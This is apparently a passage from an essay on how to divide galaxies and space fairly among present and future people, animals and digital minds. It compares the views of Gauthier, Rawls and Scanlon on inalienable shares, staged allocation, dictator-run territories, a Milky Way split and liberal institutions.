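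One remedy is to make the shares inalienable, so that nobody can sell them, pledge them for a loan or lease them out for a thousand years. The law already forbids people to sell their organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. The drawback is that this blocks trades both sides want. Someone who sold with full information can hardly complain, but her grandchildren never agreed to the sale. Their complaint supports protecting part of each share and letting people sell the rest. A chooser who follows Rawls could accept this too, because it guarantees a minimum and keeps many of the gains from trade. But even a protected share shrinks as heirs divide it. If every couple has four children, the average inheritance halves with each generation.

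### Leaving most of space for later

Another remedy is to allocate only a little now. People might divide everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth and leave each further shell, also 1,000 light-years thick, to a later competition or civic process. If stars were evenly spread, the second shell would contain seven times as much as the first and the third 19 times as much. Later rounds could include people who don't exist yet, and each round could correct mistakes in the one before. *How to make the future better* similarly recommends that governments delay decisions about space and make new global arrangements explicitly temporary.

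Those who did well in the first round could use their winnings to become more capable and win the next round, so the rules would have to correct for this. People might also clone themselves to collect more shares, so the rules would have to settle how to count clones, as they would for copied digital minds.

A bargainer that expects to grow stronger will want to delay the division, while one that is strong now will want to settle everything immediately. People who will be born before the later rounds gain most from waiting, but they have no vote on whether to wait.

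| Rule | Gauthier's bargainer | Chooser behind the veil | Scanlonian objector | Who has no seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal tickets that people can sell | Approves of the sales but not of equal tickets | Rawls's chooser wants a protected minimum | A descendant of someone who sold | People born after the sales |
| Equal shares that nobody can sell | Also objects to losing gains from trade | Rawls's chooser accepts it if trade would do little for the worst-off | Someone who has no use for her share | Anyone who was never given a share |
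| Release in stages | Accepts it if waiting improves his position | Favours it if she might be born late | Someone who needs more now and has to wait | Animals, unless a trustee joins each round |

### Territories with bad rulers

Large shares may go to governments or movements that treat their own people badly. If countries received space in proportion to their populations and could do as they liked with it, a dictator might eventually rule as many as 10^52 people. The bans on slavery and torture are meant to limit what such a ruler could do.

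The bans are hard to define. A commenter on *AI 2040* quotes the supplement as saying that finding their precise bounds might take "non-trivial reflection by advanced ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and that people would first need to know what counts as a negative experience. The answer will determine whether the ban on torture covers a caged hen or a digital mind trained never to complain. A co-author of the scenario replies that AIs might be good enough at philosophy to solve nearly all these problems, but he accepts that making them that good may be very difficult and wishes the team had thought and written about it more carefully. Until someone works out what the bans cover, weak digital minds can't count on them.

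A regime could also obey both bans and still indoctrinate everyone it ruled. Another commenter suggests a right to leave, but thinks a rule against brainwashing would be harder to write. The commenter defends the plan, arguing that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle over whose values will prevail. Religious groups used to fight wars over this, and agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most other deals people have tried.

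This is a good argument for peace between territories, but it does less for the people inside them. The Peace of Augsburg of 1555 let each German prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his lands, and let subjects who disagreed move away. But a dissenter in the Andromeda galaxy would be more than two million light-years from the Milky Way, so a right to leave would be worth little to her unless her rulers had to keep some free territory nearby.

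The commenter who defends the plan also expects few settlers to keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years. Someone else asks what would stop people from telling their AIs to keep them faithful, and expects the practice to spread as believers compete to look loyal. The defender replies that this would happen in only a small share of space, and suggests a rule against making permanent commitments without some awareness of what they exclude. That rule would help the person who makes the commitment, but not her children if she could raise them never to doubt.

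A self-interested bargainer has no objection to how another party governs, provided that party keeps its agreements, so a dictator's subjects would depend on some outsider caring enough to give something up in exchange for their freedom in a moral trade. Someone behind the veil of ignorance could turn out to be one of these subjects, and so would want firm limits on every ruler. On Scanlon's test, the subjects' complaint about being indoctrinated is much stronger than the ruler's complaint about interference. But the subjects could also object to a war over territory, so an impartial theorist might accept a dictator's share to avoid one, without conceding that the dictator is entitled to it.

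Tickets may not settle disputes over what values the AIs should have. Alexander expects each country to give its AIs its own values or leave the choice to companies and individuals. The AIs would then resolve conflicts through "incomprehensible economic bargaining among themselves". If the bargaining is incomprehensible, the losers cannot check whether the terms are fair, so it would do little for someone with Barry's motive, who wants to be able to defend her share to others. The defender of live and let live wanted a plan whose fairness an ordinary reader could see from one paragraph, and this part does not meet that standard. No one in Alexander's account sends an AI to bargain for animals, either.

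### The Milky Way for one group and the rest for another

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse sketch a simpler division, in which one group takes the Milky Way and another takes all the other galaxies. This can please both groups if they want different things. For example, a local group might value the Milky Way at 90 and everything else at 10, while an expansive group might value all matter equally and so lose almost nothing by giving up one galaxy in 20 billion.

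| Division | Value to the local group | Value to the expansive group |
|---|---|---|
| Half of everything each | 50 | 50 |
| Milky Way to the local group, the rest to the expansive group | 90 | 100 |
| The same, but the local group also gets 9.1% of the rest | 90.9 | 90.9 |

If both groups would have nothing without an agreement, the Nash solution is the second row, with a product of 9,000. Harsanyi's rule selects the same division if both groups count equally, because no other division has a total above 190. Gauthier's rule selects the third row, where each group concedes about 9.1% of the 100 it could claim, because the local group would concede 10% in the second row. A chooser who wanted to maximize the lowest value would also pick the third row, although, compared with the second, it moves nearly two billion galaxies to people who hardly want them and raises the value they get by only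 0.9. Rawls would measure shares by resources, not satisfaction, and on that measure the second row is extremely unequal.

That inequality would not trouble members of the local group who are content with one galaxy. Their descendants may want more, and could object that their ancestors gave up nearly everything on their behalf. The two groups could address this complaint by reserving some distant galaxies for descendants who change their minds. A hundredth of a percent of the total would be two million galaxies.

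The split also leaves open who gets what within the Milky Way. If all eight billion people now alive belonged to the local group, each could have about a dozen of the galaxy's hundred billion stars, but everyone might want the ones near Earth. The same arguments over leverage would then arise within the local group.

The division also leaves out anyone who belongs to neither group. Setting aside 10,000 galaxies for animals and weak digital minds would use one two-millionth of what is available. On a mutual-advantage theory, even this small share is charity, because the two groups gain nothing by giving it. On an impartial theory, refusing to give so small a share is very hard to defend, though 10,000 galaxies may still be too little.

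### Ordinary liberal institutions

*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that writers on the far future have put too much effort into imagining the best outcomes and too little into institutions. On the view it criticises, preventing a catastrophically bad future might require radical action. The paper argues that choosing the right institutions may matter more, because institutions can lead societies towards disaster or away from it, and that these writers underestimate what ordinary liberal tools can do.

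Liberal institutions usually include markets, elections, courts and individual rights, and both families of theory can support much of this. Gauthier's bargainers want secure property and enforceable contracts. Rawls's choosers put equal basic liberties before everything else. Someone applying Scanlon's test can argue that elections and courts give people a way to press their complaints. Liberal institutions also let later people revise what an earlier generation thought was fair, which a fixed division of galaxies would not.

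A market can't begin until someone owns something, and nobody owns the other galaxies yet. Liberal societies have assigned unowned land by first possession, lottery and auction, among other methods. A bargainer who can reach space early will prefer first possession, while a chooser behind the veil will want a rule that doesn't depend on who gets there first. People therefore have to settle much of the dispute over shares before they can rely on liberal institutions, or leave the territory in common until they do.

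These institutions protect people who can vote, sue or own property. Digital minds that a colony treats as equipment can do none of these things, however free the colony's elections are. Giving them full rights would help if the law also limited copying. A legislature could appoint trustees for animals and for minds too weak to use rights of their own, if enough voters wanted it to.
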